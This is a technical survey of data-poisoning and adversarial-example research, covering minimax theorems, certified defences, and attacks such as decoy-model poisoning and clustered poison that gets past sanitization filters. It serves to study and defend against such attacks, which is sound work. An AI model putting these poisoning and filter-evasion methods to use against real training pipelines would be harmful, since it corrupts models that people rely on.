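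Classification error has zero slope almost everywhere, so training algorithms minimise a surrogate loss instead. They give each input a score and predict the class from its sign, and the surrogate loss falls as the score moves further towards the correct side. A common surrogate is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys), for a score s and a label y of 1 or −1. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) proves that the order of moves doesn't matter for a wide class of surrogates, including some that are not convex. The learner may again use any scoring function, and the data may be continuous or a finite training set.

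Frank and Niles-Weed also prove that every optimal robust scoring function forms an equilibrium with every least favourable distribution, so a single attack can be optimal against all the optimal robust models. They suggest that this may help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, a pattern Szegedy and colleagues had observed. The theorem is only indirect evidence for that explanation, since Szegedy and colleagues attacked networks that were far from robust. Frank and Niles-Weed describe calculating these optimal attacks as an open problem.

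### From surrogate loss to errors

A nearly optimal surrogate loss does not guarantee few errors under attack. Suppose both classes are spread uniformly over the same ball of radius ε. The best a classifier can do is give every input the same label and be wrong half the time. Now consider a classifier whose score is 1/n everywhere except at the centre, where it is −1/n. The attacker can move any positive example to the centre and keep any negative example away from it, so this classifier is always wrong. But as n grows, its scores approach zero, and its worst-case loss approaches the optimum for any convex surrogate. No convex surrogate is therefore safe for every distribution.

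Frank uses the minimax theorems to identify when the surrogate can be trusted. The condition concerns the least favourable distribution. Suppose that at every input under that distribution, the probability of the positive class differs from one half by at least α. For the hinge loss, Frank's bound then works out as

excess error under attack ≤ (1.31 / α) × excess worst-case hinge loss,

where each excess is measured from the best achievable value. With α = 0.25, a model within 0.01 of the optimal worst-case hinge loss has an error under attack at most about 5 percentage points above the optimum. As α approaches zero the bound becomes useless, which is what the example of the overlapping balls would suggest.

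This condition is hard to check in practice. Frank points out that the clean data may satisfy it while the attacked data do not, so a user would need to know the least favourable distribution, or at least how close to even the odds are under it.

### Neural networks

A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. For example, swapping two hidden units leaves predictions unchanged, but averaging the weights before and after the swap usually produces a worse network. The theorem by Shafiee and colleagues therefore does not apply to neural networks.

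In the toy problem with the number 0, the order of moves matters if the learner may guess only −1 or 1, so that the average of two allowed guesses is no longer allowed. If the learner moves first, the attacker sends the number to the opposite end and the loss is 2. If the attacker moves first, the losses of the two guesses always add to 2, so the better guess loses at most 1. The gap is 1, even though the attacker can use any distribution in the ball.

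The result for unrestricted functions still limits the gap for networks. Call the common value for unrestricted functions V. Restricting the learner to networks can only increase its loss, and weak duality applies to any set of models, so

V ≤ poisoning value for networks ≤ robust value for networks.

If some network achieves a worst-case loss within 0.05 of V, the duality gap is at most 0.05. Frank and Niles-Weed hope that networks are flexible enough to come close to V, but do not prove it. Even if such a network exists, training may not find it.

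Equality may also be fairly uninformative here. If all training inputs with different labels are more than 2ε apart, some function classifies every perturbed input correctly, and V is zero or arbitrarily close to it. A sufficiently flexible network can then fit the training set under either order of play. The attacker cannot raise the training loss by much, but could still raise the clean risk.

### Alternating attacks and refits

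If each player responds in turn to the other's last move, they may never reach an equilibrium, even when one exists. In the regression with four copies, suppose the learner starts at w = 1 and the attacker replies by moving every input to 0.5. The learner then refits to w = 2. The attacker's best reply is now to move every input to 1.5, which leads the learner to w = 2/3. The attacker's best reply to this weight is 0.5 again, and the learner returns to w = 2. The weight alternates between 2 and 2/3 forever, although the equilibrium is at 1.

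Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that similar cycles occur in classification. Their learner fits a linear classifier with the hinge loss and a ridge penalty, and the attacker may change each feature by up to ε. Each feature has a mean of μ in the positive class and −μ in the negative class. They call a feature non-robust if |μ| ≤ ε, because the attacker can then move its class means to zero or past it.

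Suppose a feature has μ = 0.3 and the attacker has a budget of 0.5. If the learner gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts the mean of the positive class to −0.2, and the learner refits with a negative or zero weight. If the weight is negative, the attacker shifts the mean the other way, to 0.8, and the learner stops using a negative weight. Balcan and colleagues prove that with enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty, the weights never converge.

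The game nevertheless has an equilibrium, in which the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.3, bringing both class means to zero, and the learner gives the feature no weight. In the usual best response, the attacker uses the full budget of 0.5, but this reverses the feature's correlation with the label, which the learner can exploit at the next refit. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of their game has the same classifier, which ignores all non-robust features.

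In a test with 10,000 synthetic training examples, the alternating procedure produced a model that classified every clean test point correctly but none robustly. Inserting the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss and minimising the result directly made the weights much more stable. In theory, this second method leads to the robust classifier.

But their theorem assumes that the learner refits completely after each attack, whereas Mądry and colleagues update the network after each batch of perturbed inputs. If those updates are small, the learner follows the slope of the worst-case loss, and in the four-copy example it would settle close to w = 1. The proof of cycling is therefore a stronger argument against full refits than against adversarial training in general. Frank and Niles-Weed conclude more broadly from their own theorems that algorithms should optimise the model and the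 attack together instead of computing a new attack for each model.

### Adversarial examples and least favourable data

An ordinary adversarial example is a best response to one model. Shafiee and colleagues distinguish it from the attacker's equilibrium strategy, which must work against every model the learner could choose. Every equilibrium strategy is a best response to the robust model, but most best responses are not equilibrium strategies.

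In the four-copy regression with w fixed at 1, moving all four inputs to 0.5 causes a loss of 1.0, and so does moving three to 0.5 and one to 1.5. Refitting w reduces the loss to zero in the first case but cannot reduce it at all in the second. An attacker who has to poison the data before training can therefore raise the training loss only with the second attack.

For linear classifiers with the hinge loss, Shafiee and colleagues derive a condition that helps explain what least favourable data look like. Suppose the attacker can arrange a share q of the data so that the label times the input, y × x, averages to zero over that share. Then 1 − y(wᵀx) averages 1 over the share for every w. The hinge loss is never lower than this quantity, so the total expected loss is at least q, whichever linear classifier the learner picks. When the inputs are unbounded, the attacker's problem is to make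 q as large as the budget allows.

Shafiee and colleagues illustrate the distinction with images of handwritten 3s and 8s. Using ten training images and a linear classifier, they computed the robust model, a worst-case distribution for that model and a least favourable distribution. In the worst-case distribution, the altered images differed from the originals in a few pixels that looked like noise. In the least favourable distribution, some of the changes were much more meaningful. For example, one 8 came to look like a 3 but was still labelled an 8. They conclude that the altered images in the worst-case distribution can deceive only an algorithm, while those in the least favourable distribution can deceive a human.

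The condition on y × x may explain why this happens. An image that looks like a 3 but has the label 8 cancels out the correctly labelled 3s in the average, so no linear classifier can fit both. Random-looking noise aimed at one set of weights may not have that effect on another.

The experiment is small, and the researchers based their claim about humans on their own reading of the images, without testing volunteers. The attacker's budget also limited only the average change, so it could change some images a lot and leave others alone. Shafiee and colleagues prove that without limits on pixel values, this classifier has a continuum of least favourable distributions, some of which use the whole budget on one training example. The ∞-Wasserstein budget used in adversarial training limits the change to each image, so a small ε would prevent the attacker from turning any 8 into a convincing 3.

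## Linear classifiers with inserted training points

The attackers in the regression and classification examples moved existing training points, but an outsider is more likely to add new ones. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) used robust training to bound the damage any such attacker could do to a linear classifier. The same computation also produced poisoned points to insert.

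### The attack and the filter

The learner starts with n clean examples. The attacker sees all of them, knows the training method and adds εn examples with any labels. The budget ε limits how many examples the attacker can add, not how far it can move an example. The learner trains on the combined set, and the attacker wants the resulting model to have high clean risk.

If the added points can lie anywhere, a single one can sometimes change the model arbitrarily. The defender therefore removes outliers before training. Steinhardt and colleagues combine two filters. The sphere filter removes points too far from the centroid (the average position) of their labelled class. The slab filter does the same but measures distance only along the line joining the two centroids.

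In the simplest version, the filter is an oracle that knows the true centroids, so the poison cannot influence it. No real defender has this knowledge, but a realistic filter is unlikely to stop an attack that gets past the oracle.

### Bounding the damage

Let A(θ) be the average loss of model θ on the clean training examples, ℓ(θ; x, y) its loss on a single point, and F the set of points that pass the filter. Three steps connect the clean risk to a min-max problem.

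1. The clean risk is close to A(θ) if the training set is large and the learner limits the size of the weights enough to prevent overfitting.
2. Losses are never negative, so A(θ) is at most A(θ) plus the loss on the poison.
3. If the filter removes no clean points that matter, the learner's model is the one that minimises this combined loss.

The worst clean risk is therefore at most, approximately,

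max over poisons in F of [ min over θ of ( A(θ) + total loss on the poison / n ) ].

This is the poisoning value, and by weak duality it is at most the robust value. Against a fixed model, the attacker can do no better than put all εn points wherever the loss is highest within F. This gives

poisoning value ≤ min over θ of U(θ), where U(θ) = A(θ) + ε × max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y).

The first and third steps are assumptions about the data, so the result is an approximate certificate. The second step is exact, and it is the reason the robust value is informative about clean risk. In the toy problem with the number 0, the attacker replaced the clean point, so a low training loss did not guarantee a low clean risk. An attacker who can only add points leaves the clean examples in the training set, so their loss still counts towards the total training loss.

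The bound can be loose, though. Suppose a classifier has one weight w and uses the hinge loss, every clean example has y × x = 1, and the filter lets through points with y × x between −1 and 3. With ε = 0.3, U is lowest at w = 1, where the clean loss is 0 and the worst surviving point has a loss of 2, so the robust value is 0.6. An attacker who puts all the poison at y × x = −1 raises the training loss to 0.6. But the learner's best fit is still w = 1, which misclassifies the poison and classifies every clean example correctly.

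If a more permissive filter lets through points with y × x = −4, the poison pulls the weight down with a strength of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, while the clean examples pull it up with a strength of only 1. The learned weight is then w = −0.25, which misclassifies every clean example.

### The algorithm

Steinhardt and colleagues minimise U in εn rounds, starting from a model with all weights at zero. Each round has four steps.

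1. Find the point in F with the highest loss under the current model. With the hinge loss and these two filters, this means solving one small quadratic programme for each label.
2. Calculate U for the current model, and keep the lowest value found so far.
3. Add the point to the attack set.
4. Update the model using the gradient of the clean loss plus ε times the loss at that point, and scale the weights down if they exceed a fixed size.

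The lowest U is an upper bound on the poisoning value. The attack set is a candidate poison, so the lowest training loss achievable on the clean data plus this set is a lower bound.

The difference between the two bounds is at most the learner's average regret. This is the average loss of the successive models, each measured in its own round, minus the average loss of the best single model over the same rounds. Each round uses the worst point for the current model, so the successive models' average loss is an average of U values and is at least the upper bound. The best single model is the one that best fits the clean data plus the whole attack set, so its average loss is the lower bound. With a suitable step size, the average regret shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. Each round adds one poisoned example, so the guarantee is tighter for larger data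 sets.

This loop is robust training. It differs from adversarial training on images mainly in that the inner search finds a new point to insert instead of perturbing an existing one. The poison is a by-product, made up of all the worst-case points found while the model was improving.

Keeping all of those points matters. In the regression with four copies, the attacker and the learner cycled forever because each responded only to the other's last move. Here the learner takes small steps, and the attack set keeps every point added to it. If the worst point keeps switching between two places, the attack set contains points at both, in proportions that leave the learner little to gain by refitting.

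A defender cannot use the loop to repair a data set that is already poisoned, because calculating A(θ) requires the clean examples, and a defender who could identify those would train on them instead. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using the loop to test filters while designing them, on data known to be clean. The upper bound also requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks, because an attacker might steer their training towards a bad local minimum. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents certificates without the slack that such relaxations introduce.

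The certificate also assumes that the attacker inserts all the poison before training. If a system keeps learning from its users, an attacker can watch the model change and choose each new point accordingly. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) derive upper bounds for this case, again from weak duality, and show how to compute them for mean estimation and linear classifiers.

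### Resilient images and vulnerable text

Steinhardt and colleagues tested support vector machines on four data sets.

| Data set | Task | Training examples | Features | Test error without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 1% |
| Dogfish | Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1% |
| Enron | Spam and legitimate email | 4,137 | 5,166 | 3% |
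| IMDB | Positive and negative reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 12% |

The two image data sets were resilient under the oracle filter. The hinge loss is at least 1 on any misclassified example, so a bound on the average loss is also a bound on the error rate. With 30 per cent poison, the certified upper bounds on the error rate were 7 per cent for MNIST-1-7 and 10 per cent for Dogfish, and none of the attacks tested pushed the test error above 4 per cent. Except at small poisoning budgets, the models fitted the poison almost perfectly, so the bound was close to the actual loss on clean data. The loop's poison did more damage than two simpler attacks, one that inserted mislabelled copies of clean examples and one that followed the gradient of the test loss, as Biggio and colleagues had done.

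On IMDB, adding 3 per cent poisoned data raised the test error from 12 to 23 per cent, even with the oracle filter. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant words in the reviews. Each adds a dimension in which poisoned points can evade the filter, without moving the two classes further apart. Their bounds were also looser for text, because word counts must be whole numbers, a restriction they dropped when calculating the upper bound but had to respect in the attack.

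Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) develop this explanation in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*. They evaluate a version of U at the model trained normally on clean data, which gives a simple upper bound on the error. The bound is low when the classes are far apart relative to their spread and when the region where the attacker can insert points is narrow in the direction the classifier uses.

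They then attacked seven data sets with 3 per cent poison and no filter. On MNIST-1-7, where the distance between the class means was 23 per cent of the width of the permitted region, the best attack added 2.4 percentage points to the error. On Enron, where that distance was only 1 per cent of the width, it added 31.9 points. The clean error did not predict the damage well. A census data set called Adult had a clean error of 21.5 per cent but gained only 3.2 points, while a version of Enron without its borderline emails rose from 0.2 per cent to over 33 per cent. With seven data sets, the link between relative class separation and damage is only a correlation, but it matches the one-weight example, in which the damage depended on how far away the filter allowed the poison to be placed.

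### Filters that estimate the centroids

A real defender has to estimate the centroids from data that already include the poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues replaced the oracle with a filter that estimates them this way, the image data sets remained safe with up to 5 per cent poison. With 30 per cent poison, the test error reached 40 per cent on MNIST-1-7 and 22 per cent on Dogfish.

On MNIST-1-7, the attack placed almost all the poisoned points in one place, which shifted the estimated centroid of one class and rotated the slab. The poisoned points could then lie far beyond the other class's centroid without being removed, well outside the region the oracle filter would have allowed.

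This also removes the guarantee that the upper and lower bounds meet. Two poisons may each pass the filter they produce, but an equal mixture of them may produce a different filter and fail it. The minimax argument requires that the attacker can mix strategies freely, so it no longer applies.

### Stronger attacks on filters

The loop maximises the training loss, which is only a proxy for what an availability attacker wants. In the one-weight example with the stricter filter, the poison accounted for all of the training loss and did no damage. Poison that the model fits badly is also easy to find, because a defender can train once, remove the examples with the highest loss and train again.

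Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, fixed this weakness by choosing a decoy model in advance. The decoy has high error on test data but fairly low loss on the clean training data, so the learner might plausibly adopt it. The loop then accepts only points with low loss under the decoy. These points pull the learner towards the decoy, and as the learner gets closer, they begin to look like well-fitted data.

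They tested this against five filters, each of which removed 5 per cent of every class. The filters looked for points that were far from their centroid, far along the slab, far from their nearest neighbours, badly fitted by the model, or outside the main directions in which the data vary. To get past the nearest-neighbour filter, the attacker can cluster the poison so that each point has close neighbours. Koh and colleagues prove that clustering need not weaken the attack. For a two-class support vector machine and a fixed filter that lets through a convex region for each class, one poison point per class can produce any model that a more varied poison could, provided the attacker can weight the two points freely.

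With 3 per cent poison on Enron, the original loop, even with some improvements, produced a test error of only 10.0 per cent against the filter for badly fitted points. With the decoy, the error was at least 23.7 per cent against each of the five filters. On IMDB it was 29.2 per cent. A related attack, which solves directly for points that make the decoy the best fit, took 27 seconds to reach 17 per cent error on Enron, while a gradient-based attack took almost five hours. The gradient-based attack barely changed the test error on MNIST-1-7, as expected from the 2017 certificate.

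These attackers knew the clean data, the test set and the training method. When the learner used a different loss function or stopped training early, the filter for badly fitted points again prevented much of the damage. However, stronger regularisation generally made the attacks more harmful when the defender filtered by distance from the centroid. In least squares, regularisation was equivalent to robustness against perturbed inputs, but here it made the classifier less able to fit both the poison and the clean data, so it fitted the clean data worse.

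One response is to build a filter that is itself hard to poison. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) fits a model and calculates each example's gradient, which measures how that example pulls on the parameters. Poison that shifts the model must pull strongly in a consistent direction, so *Sever* finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes the examples with extreme values along it and refits the model. If the clean gradients are not too variable, the guaranteed error does not grow with the number of features. On Enron with 1 per cent poison, its test error was 7.4 per cent, compared with 13.4 to 20.5 per cent for simpler filters. In regression, however, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) found in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* that poison kept close to the clean data could get past this and other current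 defences, and that using these defences sometimes left the model worse off than using none.

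## The whole training set treated as one input

Swapping the order of play connects robust training to attacks on the training loss, but most poisoners have other goals, such as causing a wrong prediction on one chosen input. Another correspondence, which treats the whole training set as one input, covers these goals too. For a fixed learning algorithm and test input x, let F(D) be the label x receives after the algorithm trains on the data set D. F maps a training set to a label, so it is itself a classifier, and each training example is one coordinate of its input. A poisoner who alters k of the n examples to make F return the wrong label is therefore carrying out an evasion attack on F that changes k coordinates.

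Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues built a defence on this observation in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020). They pointed out that one kind of guarantee for trained classifiers holds for any function with two possible outputs, including one that trains a model and then uses it.

The designer commits to a learning algorithm and the attacker then perturbs its input. Robust training has the same order of play, so the correspondence doesn't require swapping a min and a max and doesn't depend on duality. In the toy problem with the number 0, the learner copies its only training point, so any change to that point changes the model by the same amount, and the learner has no robustness to changes in its data. A backdoor attack also fits this scheme, but the attacker perturbs both D and x.

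But F is much harder to analyse than an image classifier, because evaluating it once takes a full training run and a single coordinate can be any example the attacker can submit.

### One geometric fact behind both attacks

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) derives both evasion and poisoning attacks from concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. When points have many independent coordinates, any set of points that isn't too improbable lies close to almost every other point. For example, if 10,000 fair coins are tossed, about half of all sequences contain at least 5,000 heads. The standard deviation of the number of heads is only 50, so nearly all the remaining sequences contain at least 4,850 and can reach 5,000 with at most 150 changed tosses (1.5 per cent).

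The general statement concerns a set S with probability p in a space of m independent coordinates. A random point lies within b changes of S with probability at least

1 − e^(−b²/m) / p.

For evasion, S is the set of inputs that a trained classifier gets wrong. For poisoning, S is the set of training sets from which the learner goes on to mislabel x, and p is the probability that an untampered training set is one of them. Solving for b gives the theorem: for any γ, some attacker can raise the probability of an error on x from p to at least 1 − γ by replacing at most

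√( m × ln(1 / (pγ)) )

of the m training examples. The replacements all have correct labels.

With p = γ = 0.01, the attacker needs to replace about 300 examples in a training set of 10,000 (3 per cent) and about 3,000 in a training set of a million (0.3 per cent). If p stays the same, collecting more data therefore reduces the share this attacker needs to replace. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove a matching result for attackers who want the model's overall error to exceed some threshold.

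The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the learner is deterministic. The attacker sees the entire training set before changing anything and may insert any correctly labelled example that the distribution could have produced.

This is an existence result. The attacker in the proof switches to a nearby bad training set whenever there is one, but Mahloujifar and colleagues give no efficient way to find it, and a naive search would need a training run for every candidate. The budget also depends heavily on p, which is how often the learner fails on this particular x across fresh training sets, not its error rate across test inputs. If x is so easy that p is e^(−1000), the budget for a training set of 10,000 rises to about 3,200 examples, almost a third of the data.

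### Smoothing over the training labels

If poisoning is evasion of F, defences against evasion, such as randomised smoothing, should also protect F. At test time, the defender classifies many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label. A small perturbation of the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

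Rosenfeld and colleagues add the noise to the training labels instead. In the two-class version, each training label flips with probability q, a model trains on the result and classifies x, and the smoothed prediction is the majority vote over all possible flips. If the winning label has a share v of the vote, the prediction cannot change when an attacker flips up to r labels, provided that

r ≤ ln( 1 / (4v(1 − v)) ) / ( 2(1 − 2q) × ln((1 − q)/q) ).

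With 99 per cent of the vote, this certifies no flips at q = 0.1, four at q = 0.3 and 19 at q = 0.4. More noise hides the attacker's changes better, but it also makes the models worse and the vote closer. A more exact count, which takes longer to compute, certifies about twice as many flips.

Training a model for every noisy set of labels would be impractical, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use least squares with a ridge penalty on fixed features. The score for x is then a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. When the labels are flipped at random, the score is a sum of independent random terms, and the Chernoff bound limits how often it falls on the wrong side of the threshold. The certificate therefore needs no sampling and has no chance of failure. The method is limited to linear models whose features are learned from other data or without using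 the labels.

They tested it on the Dogfish photographs. With at most 23 label flips per test image, their attack could change an undefended model's prediction on more than 99 per cent of the images. The smoothed model classified 81.3 per cent correctly with a certificate against the same number of flips. It used very little noise, q = 0.0001, at which the formula certifies 23 flips only if the losing label's share of the vote is below 10⁻¹⁸⁴. Sampling could not establish a share that small, so the analytical bound is needed. On CIFAR-10, the method classified half the test images correctly with a certificate against 175 flips among 50,000 labels.

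These certificates apply to individual predictions, whereas the certificate for filtered linear models bounded an average loss. They hold even if the attacker uses the whole budget separately against each test image, so a single poisoned training set would usually do less damage than the certified accuracy permits.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the influence of each example more directly. It divides the training set into non-overlapping parts, trains one model on each part and combines their predictions by vote. The idea comes from a defence against attackers who change a few pixels of an image, in which each vote depends on only a small subset of the pixels.

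Suppose 51 models, each trained on its own part of the training set, vote 35 to 16 for one of two labels. An altered example that stays in its part can change at most one vote. Nine changes can reduce the result to 26 to 25 at worst, so the original label still wins, but ten could make it 25 to 26. The certified number of changes is half the winning margin, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties when there are more classes. This guarantee holds for any deterministic model, however extreme the alterations are. Ten changes succeed only if each one flips a different model's vote, so the prediction may well survive more than the certified number.

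The number of changes a vote can withstand depends on how examples are assigned to parts. Levine and Feizi compute each example's part from its own contents, so inserting or deleting one example doesn't move any of the others. An altered example may land in a different part, so one replacement counts as a deletion plus an insertion. Under this rule, the 35 to 16 vote withstands nine insertions or deletions but only four replacements.

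A stronger variant defends against attackers who can only flip labels. The image alone determines which part of the training set it goes into, so flipping its label affects only one model's vote. Every model can also learn features from all the images without their labels. The certificate in the table is the largest number of changes at which half the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

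| Data set | Training images | Attacker's changes | Models | Accuracy without attack | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | Insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | Label flips | 3,000 | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | Insertions and deletions | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | Label flips | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |
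| German traffic signs | 39,209 | Insertions and deletions | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | Label flips | 400 | 95.8% | 176 |

With k models, the certificate can never exceed k/2, but more models mean less data for each. On the digits, a model trained on about 20 images was right only half the time, but 3,000 of them together were still right 93 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10, though, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 cut each model's accuracy from 56 to 35 per cent, and the median certificate against insertions and deletions fell from nine to five.

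Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, suggest that no defence can avoid this trade-off. Suppose the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify x reliably. They conjecture that with N training examples, some possibly poisoned, every defence fails once the number of poisoned examples reaches some constant multiple of N/n. Splitting the data into parts of size n gives N/n voters, and the vote tolerates the loss of a constant fraction of them. If the conjecture is right, voting is as good as any defence up to a constant factor.

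The argument for the conjecture considers two data distributions that differ in only a share δ of their probability but give x different correct labels. A learner needs about 1/δ clean examples to tell them apart. An attacker who replaces a share δ of the examples on average can make data from one distribution look exactly like data from the other. So if n is about 1/δ, the fatal number of poisoned examples is about δN, or N/n. Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three families of problems, including classes with normal distributions.

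In practice, it also means that a learner that needs less data makes a stronger defence. Wang and colleagues added automatically altered copies of the training images, so each CIFAR-10 model needed only about half as many originals. They could then use twice as many models, and the defence tolerated roughly twice as many poisoned examples at similar accuracy. On traffic signs, it tolerated more than three times as many.

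A tolerance proportional to N is consistent with the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues, whose attacker needs only about √N replacements, because that number also depends on p. If the parts have a fixed size and each model is more likely to be right about x than wrong, adding data adds voters, and p, the probability that the majority errs by chance, falls exponentially with N. The logarithm in the theorem then grows in proportion to N, and so does the number of replacements the attacker needs.

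### Bounds carried through training

Smoothing and voting both replace the usual learner with a more robust one. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, instead certify a single model trained by ordinary gradient steps. For each parameter, they keep an interval containing every value the parameter could have reached under any allowed poisoning.

1. Each interval starts as a single number, the parameter's initial value.
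2. At each training step, the method bounds the gradient of every example in the batch over all parameter values in the current intervals.
3. For each parameter, it assumes that the attacker alters the examples which move that parameter furthest, and widens the interval to match.
4. After the last step, it certifies a test prediction if every combination of parameters in the final intervals gives the same label.

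The guarantee holds for one set of initial values, one order of examples and one choice of settings such as the learning rate. To certify against backdoors, the method also lets the test input vary in the last step.

The intervals can be far too wide because the third step allows a different set of altered examples for each parameter, while a real attacker has to choose one set. The excess width carries over into every later step. Larger batches make the intervals narrower. If each gradient lies between −1 and 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, replacing one example in a batch of 100 can directly shift a parameter by up to 0.002, compared with 0.00002 in a batch of 10,000.

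Sosnin and colleagues measured how loose the interval bounds were on a problem small enough to check by brute force, with 128 training points, ten parameters and an attacker who flips one label. The ten intervals had a total width of 339.7 and took about two seconds to compute. Writing the whole training run as one optimisation problem and solving it for each parameter took 54 minutes and reduced the total width to 15.3. Those bounds were exact, because each endpoint was a value the parameter reached when some label was flipped.

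Only the fast version has gone beyond toy problems. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on retinal scans from some of the disease classes, then retrained only its final layer on batches of 6,000 images, half of them from a new class that an attacker might have mislabelled. The certified accuracy stayed above the accuracy before retraining until about 600 of the 3,000 new images in each batch could have wrong labels. The guarantee against backdoors was weak, because even with no poisoning, changing test inputs by 0.009 brought the certified accuracy below 50 per cent.

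On handwritten digits with flipped labels, voting gave stronger guarantees than the intervals at every budget tested. It needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours of computation, while the intervals took a few seconds. The intervals beat label smoothing only when the number of flips was small.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* removes the slack by putting the altered data, every training step and the final test predictions into a single optimisation problem. Any solution the solver finds is a working attack, and its current upper bound is a valid certificate. When the attack's effect equals that bound, the answer is exact. The experiments used single-layer linear models with 80 to 320 training examples. On a set of 100 examples, the solver proved its attack optimal within an hour only for budgets of up to five label flips. Existing relaxed methods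 certified none of the test predictions in these experiments, partly because one example has so much influence in a small data set.

One of the attacks it found could alter 50 of 320 labels in a regression problem and was designed to raise the training loss over the whole run. The attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling. The min-max problems over θ cannot represent this attack, because they assume the learner always reaches the best fit.

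### Attackers who respond during training

If training is deterministic, an attacker who knows the data, the starting point and the order of examples gains nothing by watching the run, because they can simulate it in advance. Watching does help when clean data arrive at random, as in a system that keeps learning from its users. In Bose and colleagues' model of this case, each new example has a small fixed probability of coming from the attacker, who chooses it after seeing the current model.

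Let ℓ(θ) be the damage done by the model θ, and let θ′ be the model after the next update, which is random. Suppose someone can find a function λ and a number B such that, for every θ and every poison the attacker may choose,

ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) ≤ B.

Summing this over many steps cancels all the λ terms except the first and last, so if λ stays bounded, the long-run average damage is at most B. The attacker can do more than B at some steps, but only by lowering λ, and has to do less at others to raise it again. Any λ gives a valid certificate, and a better choice gives a smaller B. Bose and colleagues consider only quadratic functions for λ, which makes the search manageable but can leave the bound loose.

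They computed certificates for linear classifiers on pairs of image classes, with 1 to 5 per cent of the examples poisoned. The attacks they tried always did less damage than the certificates allowed, so the true worst case lies between the two. They also trained a linear model to predict how helpful people would rate a chatbot's answers. When the learning rate and regularisation were badly chosen, the attacks did more damage and the certificates were weaker. Choosing these settings with the certificate in mind made the model more robust. They left extending the method to deep networks for future work.

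## Adversarial training on slightly perturbed images

The guarantees from voting and smoothing depend on how many training examples the attacker alters, so they no longer hold if the attacker alters every example slightly. A delusive attack can do this while keeping every label correct and the images normal to a human eye. Filtering doesn't help either, because a filter that removed every altered image would leave nothing to train on. Tao and colleagues propose keeping the poisoned images and running adversarial training on them as if they were clean. Their proof in support of this defence is short and doesn't require swapping a min and a max.

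### Reversing the attacker's move

Let D be the clean distribution and D̂ the poisoned one. For a model f, let R(f, D) be its clean risk and R_adv(f, D̂) its adversarial risk on the poisoned data, meaning its expected loss when each poisoned input moves to the worst point within ε. The theorem by Tao and colleagues states that for every model f, and every D̂ in the ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε around D,

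R(f, D) ≤ R_adv(f, D̂).

The only new step in the proof uses the symmetry of distance. If every poisoned input lies within ε of its clean original, every clean input lies within ε of its poisoned version, so D is in the ball of radius ε around D̂. The adversarial risk on D̂ equals the highest expected loss over that ball, so the expected loss on D cannot exceed it.

The real attacker has finished altering the images before training begins, so the adversary in the training loop is simulated. The learner searches around each poisoned image because the original image is nearby.

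In least squares, robust training on clean data and ordinary training on optimally poisoned data reached the same value. This theorem instead gives an upper bound on the clean risk of any one model, for any loss, without comparing an optimal attack with an optimal defence. The bound may be too high to be useful. In the toy problem with the number 0, suppose the attacker moves the point to 1. A robust learner with ε = 1 then considers every position between 0 and 2 and guesses 1, as an ordinary learner would. The clean loss and the bound are both 1, so the theorem holds, but the defence doesn't reduce the clean loss.

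The theorem also requires the defender's budget to be at least as large as the attacker's. If the defender in the toy problem uses a budget of 0.5, the worst-case loss around the poisoned point is only 0.5, while the clean loss is still 1.

A further argument, which Tao and colleagues don't make, bounds the damage before anyone sees the poison. Every point within ε of a poisoned input is within 2ε of the clean one, so the lowest adversarial risk on the poisoned data is at most the lowest on the clean data with a budget of 2ε. If some model can withstand evasion attacks of size 2ε, a learner who fully minimises the adversarial risk on the poisoned data will therefore have a clean risk no higher than that model's adversarial risk. A real learner has only a sample and an imperfect optimiser, so it may not reach this minimum. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their defence relies on adversarial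 training generalising to new examples, but they don't bound the resulting error.

### An earlier version for regression

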